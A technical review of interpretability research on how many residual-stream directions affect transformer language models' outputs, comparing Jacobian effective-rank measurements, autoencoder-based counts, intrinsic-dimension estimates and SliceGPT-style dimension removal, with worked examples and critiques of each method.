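The reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report who thought superposition unnecessary also argued that any model that works well would have plateaus. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question after different sets of worked examples. The activations will differ slightly, but the right answer stays the same, so a good model's output cannot depend much on those differences. The same should hold around most real activations. Training doesn't reward stability around activations that no text produces, which would explain why random starting points lack plateaus.

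Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether the model uses superposition. But he thought the argument explained why a model should be insensitive, not how it becomes so. He rejected the possibility that the perturbation reaches the output but leaves the top answer unchanged because its lead is large, since KL divergence would still detect the change. He also doubted that the final normalisation or the softmax was responsible, because when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, steps towards real activations no longer had more effect than steps towards random ones. The remaining explanation was that later layers shrink the perturbation when the activation is a normal one, which he regarded as some form of error correction.

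The twelfth-layer test is weaker support than it first seemed, because it compared two kinds of direction and Lee and Heimersheim later traced much of the difference between them to the choice of baseline. The results from GPT-2 Large are better evidence that the network itself flattens the response, and they partly explain how. The MLPs flatten it a little at a time, which they could do with or without superposition.

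Another possibility, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note, is that real activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that later layers pull stray activations back towards it without treating individual features specially. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that later layers partly undo perturbations to small subspaces close to the prediction, which fits several of these accounts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of correction, which happens when the model runs normally, without added noise. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers systematically counteracted each other's contributions to the residual stream.

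### What would tell the explanations apart

Beyond plateaus, the theory of computation in superposition makes the more specific prediction that a step along one feature should change the model's output more than an equally long step split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's exponent p measures this difference, and a value above 2 means that the single-feature step has the larger effect.

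A quadratic response, where p is 2, cannot show the preference for many features at once. Its matrix has at most d perpendicular eigenvectors, and its response to an even mixture of two of them is the average of their separate responses. If two features have sensitivities of 100 and 1, their mixture has a sensitivity of 50.5, so the model would respond far more strongly to this meaningless mixture than to the weaker feature.

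Their controls make it unlikely that the result is an artifact of the method. In Gemma 2 9B, the contrastive directions gave a mean p of 2.42, compared with 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations averaged in the same way. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. The contrastive directions still gave a p above 2 when the researchers perturbed later layers, added vectors instead of rotating, or measured the output with KL divergence.

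They also tried the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from more features than it has neurons. The true features of this network are known, and p was between 3 and 3.4 along them. In one example with 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons, the output crossed the threshold after the activation moved about 4.2 units along a single feature, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 along a random direction. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave a p of only 2.3 to 2.6. The values in language models could therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features. However, the artificial network differs from a transformer in many ways, so its exact numbers are a poor guide to those in language models.

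This is evidence that the network treats some directions specially, which does not obviously follow from the correct-behaviour argument. It is not yet evidence for superposition, because a network with one threshold for each of d perpendicular features would also give a p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions, which would all fit in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 9B without superposition.

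Finding more than d directions at a single layer would distinguish between the explanations if the model responded to each direction more readily than to its mixtures with the others. Without superposition, a layer could not have that many such directions. A plateau around a new combination of known features would also favour error correction, because the model could not have learned the correct behaviour for a combination that never occurs in text.

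Neither test is easy with current tools. Searching for directions with a high p is the natural way to build a large set, but in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's preliminary attempts it found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. A count made that way would need an independent check that the model uses those directions.

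## Why do measured counts range from about seven to about two thousand?

Two preprints from May 2026 give very different counts for models of broadly similar design. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts find that a small change at the start of Llama 3.1 8B reaches the end mainly along about seven of 4,096 directions. Sarkar and Deka estimate that 1,990 of the 2,304 directions at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B affect the output.

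The figure of seven is an effective rank computed from derivatives. The figure of 1,990 is the ceiling of a curve fitted to counts of sparse autoencoder features, and the evidence for that ceiling is weak. The studies also use different layers, endpoints and ways of combining inputs, and any of these can change a count several-fold.

### Multiplying Jacobians through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts treat each layer as a function that turns one activation into the next. The layer's Jacobian is then a square matrix that converts a small change in its input into the resulting change in its output. In a model with 32 layers, the product of the Jacobians converts a small change before the first layer into the change after the last:

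P₀ = J₃₁ J₃₀ … J₁ J₀

The singular values of P₀ measure how much the network stretches a change along each of d perpendicular directions. Fernando and Guitchounts square these values and compute the effective rank. They use the last token of each of 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Width | Effective rank of P₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 |
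| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 4,096 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | 4,096 | about 326 |

The product of many layers can have a low effective rank even if no single layer amplifies any direction much more than the others. Suppose a space has two dimensions, and each layer multiplies a change along one direction by 1.2 and leaves the other alone. One layer has an effective rank of 1.97. After 32 layers, a change along the first direction has grown 342-fold and the effective rank is 1.0001, but a change along the second direction keeps its original size. An effective rank therefore cannot establish Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end.

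They also say that training lowers OLMo's count by two orders of magnitude. That is true if the comparison is with the untrained model's last layer alone, which has an effective rank of about 4,006. For the product of all layers, the count drops from 326 to 42, a factor of about eight. The true drop is probably larger, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values when they multiplied OLMo's Jacobians. The untrained model's spectrum is nearly flat, so this cutoff must have removed much of it.

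The cutoff matters less when a few values dominate. Gemma's effective rank was 5.9 with a full decomposition and 5.92 in a later test that kept 512 values.

### Averages and isolated layers

Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, one per sample, and also averaged them. They don't state whether the products use the individual Jacobians or the averages. The averages seem more likely, because the paper reports a single effective rank for each product, with no spread across samples. In addition, a separate test that did use the averages gave the trained models effective ranks close to the main results for Llama (7.1) and Gemma (5.9), though not for OLMo (55.5).

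Averaging Jacobians over inputs can lower the measured count because effects with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a change along direction A always raises one later quantity by 1, while a change along direction B raises another by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The Jacobian J has an effective rank of 2 on every input, because both directions have equally large effects. The average of J has an effective rank of only 1, because the effects of B cancel. Sarkar and Deka's definition averages JᵀJ instead, which keeps both directions because squaring removes the signs.

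If the products do use averages, the count of seven describes a linear map common to all the samples and would miss sensitive directions whose effects vary from passage to passage. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive subspace changes with context, which suggests that there are many such directions.

The Jacobians also come from an artificial setting. Fernando and Guitchounts took each activation from a full passage but ran it through the layer as if the token stood alone. In ordinary text, changing the activation can alter how attention mixes in information from earlier positions. A lone token attends only to itself, whatever its activation. These Jacobians therefore leave out any effect that works by redirecting attention, and it is hard to guess whether including such effects would raise or lower the count.

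### Removing non-normality

Fernando and Guitchounts trace much of the concentration to non-normality. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The sizes of its eigenvalues then determine how much it stretches each direction. A non-normal matrix can stretch some directions far more than its eigenvalues suggest. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 1.001. Replacing the 10 with 0 raises the effective rank to 2 without changing the eigenvalues.

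The Schur decomposition separates these two parts for any square matrix. It rewrites the matrix in a perpendicular basis where the eigenvalues lie on the diagonal and all the non-normality lies above it. Fernando and Guitchounts decomposed every layer's average Jacobian this way, multiplied the entries above the diagonal by a constant, and recomputed the product.

| Model | Entries set to zero | As trained | Entries doubled |
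|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the non-normal part raises the effective rank by a factor of about six in each model. Llama's effective rank is then still only 45, about 1% of its width, so something else must also concentrate the spectrum.

Fernando and Guitchounts ran two controls. Replacing the entries with a random matrix of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so size alone doesn't explain the concentration. Keeping the entries but choosing the basis at random gave an effective rank of 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The pattern of the entries therefore seems to account for most of the concentration in Llama, while in OLMo the concentration also seems to depend on the learned basis. The test uses a product of linear approximations, so it doesn't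 measure how such changes would affect a running model's predictions.

### From the final residual stream to the logits

P₀ ends at the residual stream after the last layer, before the final normalisation and the unembedding. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the effective rank of P₀ as an upper bound on the number of independent features that can reach the logits. However, multiplying P₀ by another matrix can raise its effective rank, even though it can't raise its exact rank.

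Suppose P₀ has singular values of 10 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.06. If the next step shrinks the stronger direction by a factor of 10, both values become 1 and the effective rank rises to 2. The final normalisation could have a similar effect, because it removes small changes along the activation, however much the earlier layers amplified them. The softmax then changes the weighting again.

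So the count of seven may be too high or too low as an estimate of how many directions affect the next-token distribution.

### How attribution patching works

Sarkar and Deka define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over a body of text, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. They used a shortcut called attribution patching to count the autoencoder features that seemed to affect the output, and did not compute this matrix.

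To measure a feature's effect directly, one replaces its value and reruns the rest of the model. Doing this for every feature would take thousands of runs per input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

1. Run the model on two inputs and record the value of every feature in both.
2. Choose a number that summarises the output, such as the gap between two logits, and compute its derivative with respect to every feature with one backward pass.
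3. Multiply each derivative by the difference between the feature's two values.

Suppose a feature has the value 3 on the first input and 1 on the second, and the derivative on the first input is 0.2. The estimated effect of replacing the 3 with the 1 is 0.2 × (1 − 3) = −0.4. *AtP* (2024) reports that the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many features there are.

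The method assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the resulting error into a quadratic term, usually the larger part, and a remainder. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with direct replacement and found that they were typically about twice the true effects.

### Counting features in wider autoencoders

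Sarkar and Deka applied attribution patching to seven autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest has 16,384 features, and each of the others has twice as many as the one before. They chose versions with roughly the same average number of active features per token, because more active features would raise the scores.

They scored every feature on 200 prompts, then set a threshold that the top 2% of features in the smallest autoencoder exceeded. They kept this threshold for the larger autoencoders and counted the features above it. If the model has a limited number of causal directions, they reasoned, the count should eventually level off. They therefore fitted the curve

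N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ))

where m is the number of features in the autoencoder, κ is the level the curve approaches and τ controls how quickly it gets there. The best fit had κ = 1,990 and τ = 881,000. The last column of the table evaluates the curve at each size.

| Features in the autoencoder | Features above the threshold | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
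| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 893 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The fit uses only the last four rows. Sarkar and Deka attribute the earlier dip to feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several weaker ones that each fall below the threshold. They could not test this properly because they had not saved the autoencoders' directions.

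### Does the count level off?

No autoencoder had more than 1,427 features above the threshold, so the estimate of 1,990 depends on the curve continuing to flatten. The data show little sign of this. When the autoencoder last doubled in size, the count rose by 87%. A straight line, which never levels off, fits the same four points with less than a third of the curve's squared error.

Sarkar and Deka's estimate of 1,990 dimensions has a 95% bootstrap interval of 545 to 5,130, although a layer of width 2,304 cannot have more than 2,304 dimensions. They call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate but regard its ratio to the width, 0.86, as more robust because another curve gave 0.77. However, the width is fixed, so the ratio is exactly as uncertain as the estimate, and the same interval corresponds to ratios between 0.24 and 2.2.

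The count also depends on the threshold for calling a feature causal. Sarkar and Deka's main claim is that the number of causal features grows more slowly than the number of features that fire at all. Between the smallest and largest autoencoders, the number of causal features grew 4.35-fold, while the number that fire grew 15.6-fold. With a threshold a tenth as high, the number of causal features grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number that fire. The result failed a robustness test they had specified in advance, which required growth below tenfold at four of five thresholds, because only three met that limit. They argue that the lower thresholds no longer separate signal from noise.

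### Features are not dimensions

Even if the count had leveled off, it might not have measured the number of dimensions, because a model can have more features than dimensions. In a version of the experiment that let the number of active features vary, 28,801 features exceeded the threshold in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka attribute the excess to the extra active features but acknowledge that several features can share a causal direction. Holding the number of active features constant lowers the count but doesn't make the remaining features independent.

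The same problem affects their participation ratio of about 280, which they report as a rough lower bound on dimensionality that doesn't depend on a threshold. They compute it from the features' scores, so it measures how evenly the scores are spread over features. If 280 features had equal scores and pointed in the same direction, the ratio would be 280, but the true dimensionality would be 1.

Their controls suggest that the count depends heavily on the autoencoder. The encoder determines how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder holds the features' directions. With a random encoder, the count for the smallest autoencoder rose from 328 to 3,040. With random decoder directions, it was still 225. The language model was the same throughout, so these differences can't reflect its dimensionality.

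In a further test, they built an artificial problem with 50 known causal directions and trained 24 autoencoders on it. None recovered any of the directions, even by a loose standard. They conclude that their count does not recover a set of causal directions.

Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B both have exactly 328 causal features at the smallest autoencoder size because Sarkar and Deka set the threshold separately for each model at the top 2% of features, and 2% of 16,384 is 328. They acknowledge this but still present the match as evidence that model size makes no difference. The same rule gives 2,622 features in Llama 3.1 8B, where the autoencoder has 131,072 features and takes an MLP's output as input. Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of 6.7 for the same model, but the autoencoder's size fixed the count of 2,622 in advance.

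### Where the gradient is taken

For attribution patching, Sarkar and Deka take the derivative of the KL divergence between the clean and patched outputs. This divergence has zero slope at the unperturbed activation, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also notes. If they had taken the derivative there, as standard attribution patching does, every score would be zero apart from rounding error.

Their scores are not zero, so they presumably took the derivative somewhere else. Their formula uses an activation hʳ but does not define it. hʳ could be the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activation, where the divergence is generally above zero and has a nonzero slope.

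In that case, the scores would measure something odd. Let e be the reconstruction error, and let feature i have strength f and direction v. For small errors, the slope of the divergence at the reconstruction is Ke, where K is the sensitivity matrix, so the feature's score is

|f · vᵀKe|

By the quadratic formula, removing the feature from the original activation causes a divergence of

½ f² · vᵀKv

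Suppose K weights all directions equally, with every eigenvalue equal to 1, and two perpendicular features each have a strength of 1. Removing either one causes a divergence of 0.5. If the reconstruction error is 0.1 units along the first feature, the first feature scores 0.1 and the second scores 0. If a better autoencoder halves the error, the first feature's score falls to 0.05, although removing it still causes a divergence of 0.5.

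This would affect the fitted curve because larger autoencoders usually have smaller errors. Their features' scores would tend to be lower, so fewer features would exceed a fixed threshold, and the count could grow slowly even if the number of causal features grew faster. Whether this happened depends on what hʳ is.

The accuracy checks also give mixed results. On 1,000 features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of direct replacement but only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero, even though Sarkar and Deka's formula estimates exactly that effect for each feature. The correlation with the effects of setting features to their average was 0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero.

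A second-order score avoids the problem of a vanishing slope. Picozzi zeroed features of a Pythia 410M autoencoder in 303 interventions and predicted each divergence with the quadratic formula. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergences. The test covers only 57 features from one layer, but it suggests the quadratic formula is a better basis for this kind of count.

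### One spectrum, many counts

Doubts about 1,990 aside, the counting rules could produce a large gap by treating a long tail of small eigenvalues differently. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues at the output fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank over ranks 2 to 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Picozzi measured them in standardised coordinates, so the eigenvalues of K at a middle layer may follow a different pattern.

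The table compares two hypothetical spectra for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one where the kth eigenvalue is 1/k and one where it is 1/k². It includes the stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest.

| Counting rule | Eigenvalues 1/k | Eigenvalues 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Participation ratio | 42 | 2.5 |
| Effective rank | 303 | 5.1 |
| At least 1% of the largest eigenvalue | 100 | 10 |
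| At least 0.01% of the largest eigenvalue | 2,304 | 100 |

The 1/k spectrum alone can produce any count from 8 to 2,304, nearly the whole range between the two preprints. Comparing the columns also shows that a steeper spectrum can reduce the effective rank from 303 to 5. Multiplying Jacobians through many layers tends to steepen a spectrum, so Llama as a whole could have a low effective rank and still have a long tail of weaker directions.

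Published measurements show smaller versions of the same effect. *CAST* (2025) fits a linear map between successive layers of GPT-2 and counts the singular values above a cutoff. At layer 3, the count is 64 with a cutoff of 0.1 and 507 with a cutoff of 0.00000001. Fernando and Guitchounts cite work by Golden that found a stable rank of 1 to 3 for Llama 3.2 3B. Golden also changed the matrix by holding the model's nonlinear parts fixed, but the stable rank is always the smallest of the three rank measures in the table.

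Participation ratio and effective rank give counts that differ by a factor of three or four in the GPT-2 small spectra that Wang and colleagues measured.

### One input or many

Pooling many inputs could raise the count by a much larger factor. Suppose each input has seven equally sensitive directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the directions for different inputs are unrelated. The participation ratio is then 7 for each input, about 870 for the matrix averaged over 200 inputs, and about 1,730 for the matrix averaged over 1,000.

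The two measures diverge when inputs share only some of their sensitive directions. Suppose each input has seven directions in common with all the others and seven of its own, and the output is equally sensitive to all 14. Both the participation ratio and the effective rank are then 14 for each input. After averaging over 200 inputs, the participation ratio is about 28 and the effective rank is roughly 170. The participation ratio depends mostly on the shared directions, while the effective rank also reflects the many directions that matter on only a few inputs.

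Sarkar and Deka's definition combines pooling with effective rank, so it should give a high count even if each prediction depends on few directions. It also leaves out the probability weighting in K, so changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens count as much as changes to the logits of likely ones. Their causal dimensionality could therefore be close to the model's full width, but their autoencoder counts are poor evidence for this.

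| Study | Model and layers | Inputs | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, layers 6, 18 and 27 | one at a time | 3.2 to 6.1, effective rank of K |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, layers 8, 16 and 24 | one at a time | 4.3 to 5.6, effective rank of K |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | probably averaged | 6.7, effective rank of P₀ᵀP₀ |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layers 3 to 11 | one at a time | 18 to 131, effective rank of K |
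| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 200 prompts pooled | 280, participation ratio of feature scores |
| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 200 prompts pooled | 1,427 features, or 1,990 from the curve |

The two results for Llama models measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Wang and colleagues included the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts stopped before all three. Wang and colleagues also kept only 50 directions for the larger models and chose contexts in which a few verb forms were likely.

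That choice of text probably lowers the counts. In 14 models, Picozzi predicted a soft count of directions at the output more accurately from the next-token probabilities alone than from those probabilities and the unembedding together. The number of plausible next tokens therefore seems to strongly influence the number of sensitive directions. Even among Wang and colleagues' selected contexts, the effective rank varies widely, with the middle half ranging from 52 to 154 at layer 11 of GPT-2 small.

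The count also depends on which layers are measured. Fernando and Guitchounts' effective rank for Llama is 6.7 for the whole network but about 436 for the last layer alone, and the cutoff of 512 singular values limits the last-layer figure. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' median is about seven times as high at layer 11 as at layer 3. Counts from the first layer of one model and the middle of another would probably differ even if the methods were otherwise the same.

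We can't tell from the published numbers how much each of these causes contributes to the roughly 300-fold gap, because the studies differ in several ways at once. The effect of pooling would be fairly easy to isolate. Wang and colleagues computed K exactly for 100 contexts at each of four layers of GPT-2 small. Averaging those matrices and recomputing the effective rank would show how much pooling raises the count when the model, layer, text and counting rule stay the same.

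## How many dimensions can be removed at once?

On ordinary text, deleting 30% of the residual stream's directions noticeably damages most of the models tested, and deleting half damages them badly. If Llama 3.1 8B's predictions depended on only about seven directions, one could delete far more than that, all of the other 4,089, and leave the predictions intact.

### Why removal is a harsher test

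A typical sensitivity test adds a short step along one direction, whereas removing dimensions subtracts the activation's whole component along every removed direction, usually at all positions and layers.

By the quadratic formula, removing a set of K's eigenvectors causes a divergence of about

½ Σ λᵢcᵢ²

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue, cᵢ is the activation's component along that eigenvector, and the sum runs over the deleted directions. The earlier example had 764 weak directions with eigenvalues of 0.01. If the activation has a component of 1 along each of them, deleting one gives a divergence of 0.005, but deleting all of them gives 3.8, which would wreck most predictions.

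That deletion also moves the activation about 28 units, so the formula may no longer hold. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that the discarded part of a perturbation adds to the quadratic estimate at most half its squared length times the largest discarded eigenvalue. Their bound applies only near the original activation.

When directions are deleted at every position, attention also carries the altered information from earlier positions to later ones. Deleting them at every layer also changes the input that later layers receive.

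Deleting a direction has no effect if activations have no component along it. The damage therefore depends both on how sensitive the output is to a direction and on how far activations extend along it.

### Variation and sensitivity can disagree

Most removal methods keep the directions in which activations vary most, because these are easy to compute from a sample of activations. They are not necessarily the directions that affect the output.

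Suppose activations vary in two perpendicular directions, and the model is choosing between "Paris" and "Rome".

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of activations | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share of the total variance | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Change in the logit gap per unit step | 0.01 | 4 |
| Typical change in the gap if we replace the component with its average | 0.1 | 2 |

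The first direction has nearly all the variance, but the second has 20 times as much effect when removed. A method that kept only the first would reconstruct the activations almost perfectly but lose most of what determines the answer.

Real models are less extreme than this on average. Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that GPT-2 is generally more sensitive to changes along directions in which its activations vary more. But there are exceptions, and a low-variance direction may also affect later text.

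### Intrinsic dimension

Other researchers study the intrinsic dimension of activations, which is how many numbers are needed to specify where an activation lies among all those a model produces. It can be much lower than the number of directions in which activations vary. For example, a curve can wind through all 4,096 dimensions and have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along it, identifies each point. Deleting all but one direction would flatten the curve onto a line, where different parts of it would overlap. An intrinsic dimension of 10 therefore doesn't mean that a model could work with only 10 directions.

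A common estimator of dimension, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so in high dimensions the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. If points are evenly spread locally, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so an average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20 dimensions.

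Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied this estimator to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for many layers, and rose again near the end. In three image models, it peaked at 25 to 32, then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the layers. The two larger image models had a second, shallower peak.

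These figures are for activations averaged over all positions in a sequence. In one test, averaging lowered the estimate but left the shape of the profile similar. The work on text was preliminary. GPT-2 XL showed no second peak like that of the image models, while Llama 2 70B showed three peaks.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied text more thoroughly. It used five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, all of width 4,096, and took the activation at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. To reduce the effect of noise, its estimator compares more distant neighbours than TwoNN does, typically around the 32nd and 64th. Halving or doubling those ranks made little difference.

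The estimates were on the order of 10 in every model. In four models they peaked in a band of layers that started around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20 of 32. In OPT 6.7B the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. A smaller peak usually appeared near the end. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the estimates stayed low throughout, so the main peak seems to depend on the model processing meaningful text.

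They also report that models with earlier peaks predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the loss. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 15 data points come from only five models.

Mudarisov and colleagues found that the participation ratio of K, which reflects sensitivity, generally grows towards the later layers, whereas these estimates of intrinsic dimension mostly peak earlier. The studies use different models and methods, but the contrast is another reason not to treat variation as a substitute for sensitivity.

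The estimates may not measure intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions, with an error that grows with the true dimension. They also prove that a function that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can lower the dimension but not raise it, so it cannot spread a line over a sheet, for example. They argue that nearly all network layers are such functions, so the early rise in the estimates, which they found in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, cannot be a rise in the true dimension.

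This argument needs some care for activations at the last token, because a layer computes the last activation from those at all earlier positions. Its dimension could therefore grow even if the dimension of the whole sequence does not. But there are only finitely many 20-token texts, and a finite set of points has a true dimension of zero, so the estimates must describe how the sampled activations are spread at a particular distance scale. The experiment with shuffled text suggests that this may still be informative.

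*The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which looks at how activations move during reasoning, reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 across subjects and model sizes, although the overall dimensionality varied widely. Like the other estimates, this one does not identify any directions that one could delete.

### Removing directions for a single text

An informal experiment by the pseudonymous blogger tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, did delete directions, choosing them separately for each text. The procedure had four steps:

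1. Run Llama 3 8B on a text and stack the vectors from all layers and tokens into one matrix with 4,096 columns.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to rank 4,096 perpendicular directions by how far the vectors extend along them.
3. Keep the first n directions, and project each layer's output onto them before adding it to the residual stream.
4. Search for the n at which the model gives the text its original probability again.

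For a short passage beginning "I believe the meaning of life is", 1,886 directions, or 46% of the width, could be removed at once. When the restricted model continued the same opening itself, its text was on topic but ungrammatical: "to find happy. We is the meaning of life."

The probability test can miss this damage. It gives the model the correct preceding words at every step, while a model writing its own text has to continue from its mistakes. A text's total probability can also return to its original value if some words become more likely and others less likely. Measuring the KL divergence at each position would have detected those changes.

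The figure of 1,886 has other limitations. The projection applies only to what the layers add, so the token's embedding still enters the residual stream at full width. Pooling all the layers could make the count too high. If each of 32 layers used 100 directions of its own, the pooled count would be 3,200, though no layer would use more than 100.

The passage's length also limits how many directions its vectors can span. Its roughly 70 tokens produce about 2,200 vectors across 32 layers, and these can span at most about 2,200 directions. The 1,886 retained directions are less than half of the model's width but most of that maximum.

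With four texts, the subspaces contained 64% of the dimensions on average, or about 2,600. The overlap between any two was within about 1% of that expected for unrelated random subspaces. For example, two random subspaces that each contain half the dimensions share about a quarter of them. But a text as short as the one above cannot fill 2,600 dimensions, so the decomposition has to fill the rest with arbitrary directions, which would make the subspaces look more random than they are.

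In a larger test, tailcalled used 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt, most of them maths problems. For each direction, tailcalled added up the share of its squared length that lay in each text's subspace. The total was about 625 for the least-used direction and close to 1,291 for the most-used one. Tailcalled concludes that even the least-used direction is used in about half the texts, and that Llama 3 8B therefore has no directions reserved for particular subjects.

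A total of 625 does not establish that, because it could mean either that half the texts' subspaces contain the whole direction or that every text's subspace contains about half of it. The range is wider than unrelated subspaces would produce, since this many of them would cover every direction almost equally. Some directions therefore seem to be common to nearly all the texts.

The post describes the work as "kind of a null result" from a few days of experimenting. It lists several choices that might have changed the outcome, including ranking directions by size rather than by their effect on the text's probability.

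### SliceGPT

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) tested removing dimensions on general text to make models smaller and faster. The method relies on the rotation symmetry described earlier. LayerNorm breaks part of that symmetry, so the method first moves LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves RMSNorm.

They then run the model on a calibration text, usually 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and compute the principal components of the activations at each block. They rotate the stream so that the components with the most variance come first, and remove the last coordinates by deleting the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices. When Ashkboos and colleagues skipped the rotation and deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

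The best rotation differs from block to block, so the method inserts an extra matrix into each residual connection to convert from one rotation to the next. These matrices add parameters, so the model loses a smaller share of its parameters than of its width. Removing a quarter of Phi-2's width cuts its parameters by about a fifth, from about 2.8 to 2.2 billion.

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, without any retraining.

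| Share of width removed | OPT 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.12 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 10.27 | 5.89 | 3.69 |
| 20% | 10.66 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| 30% | 11.33 | 8.12 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 15.39 | 17.17 | 8.86 |

Removing 30% of the dimensions raises perplexity by 12% in OPT 13B but by about 50% in the two Llama models. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the gap to the Llama models' flatter spectrum, in which no small set of components dominates.

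They also conclude that larger models tolerate slicing better. This is clear for OPT, where 30% slicing raises perplexity by 59% in the smallest model and 6% in the largest. For Llama 2, it depends on the measure, because perplexity rises less in absolute terms in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, but slightly more in proportion (52% against 48%).

Accuracy on other tasks depends heavily on the calibration text. The next table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks after removing 30% of the width. Alpaca is a collection of instructions and answers. Guessing would score about 35%.

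| Model | Original | Calibrated on Wikipedia | Calibrated on Alpaca | Alpaca, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 66.2 | 64.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.0 | 51.5 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Phi-2 | 72.2 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 63.5 |

Llama 2 7B loses about half of its advantage over guessing with Wikipedia calibration. Some directions that vary little on Wikipedia text evidently matter for the benchmarks. Calibrating on Alpaca gives better results, which Ashkboos and colleagues attribute to its similarity to the benchmark tasks. They found no retraining settings that improved the OPT models.

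According to the paper's abstract, slicing preserves 99% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 90% of Phi-2's. Those figures are for removing 25% of the width, with Alpaca calibration and retraining. Without retraining, they are 96% and 87%. Such percentages also make slicing look better than it is, because a model that guessed would keep almost half of Llama 2 70B's original score.

Another of their experiments shows that variance is a limited guide to how much to remove from each layer. They removed however many directions accounted for a fixed share of each layer's variance, rather than the same share of every layer. At about the same overall reduction, this lowered perplexity from 12.10 to 11.94 in OPT 6.7B but raised it from 6.84 to 7.63 in Llama 2 7B. Mudarisov and colleagues' allocation, based on K, also helped some models more than others, though it reduced the rank of weight matrices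 rather than the width of the stream.

### Work after SliceGPT

*IrekoGPT* (2026) points out that slicing an early layer changes the activations that reach later ones. The principal components of those activations therefore depend on what the method has already removed. A layer's ranking of directions may differ between a 10% cut and a 30% cut, so it is hard to use a single ranking to count the dispensable ones.

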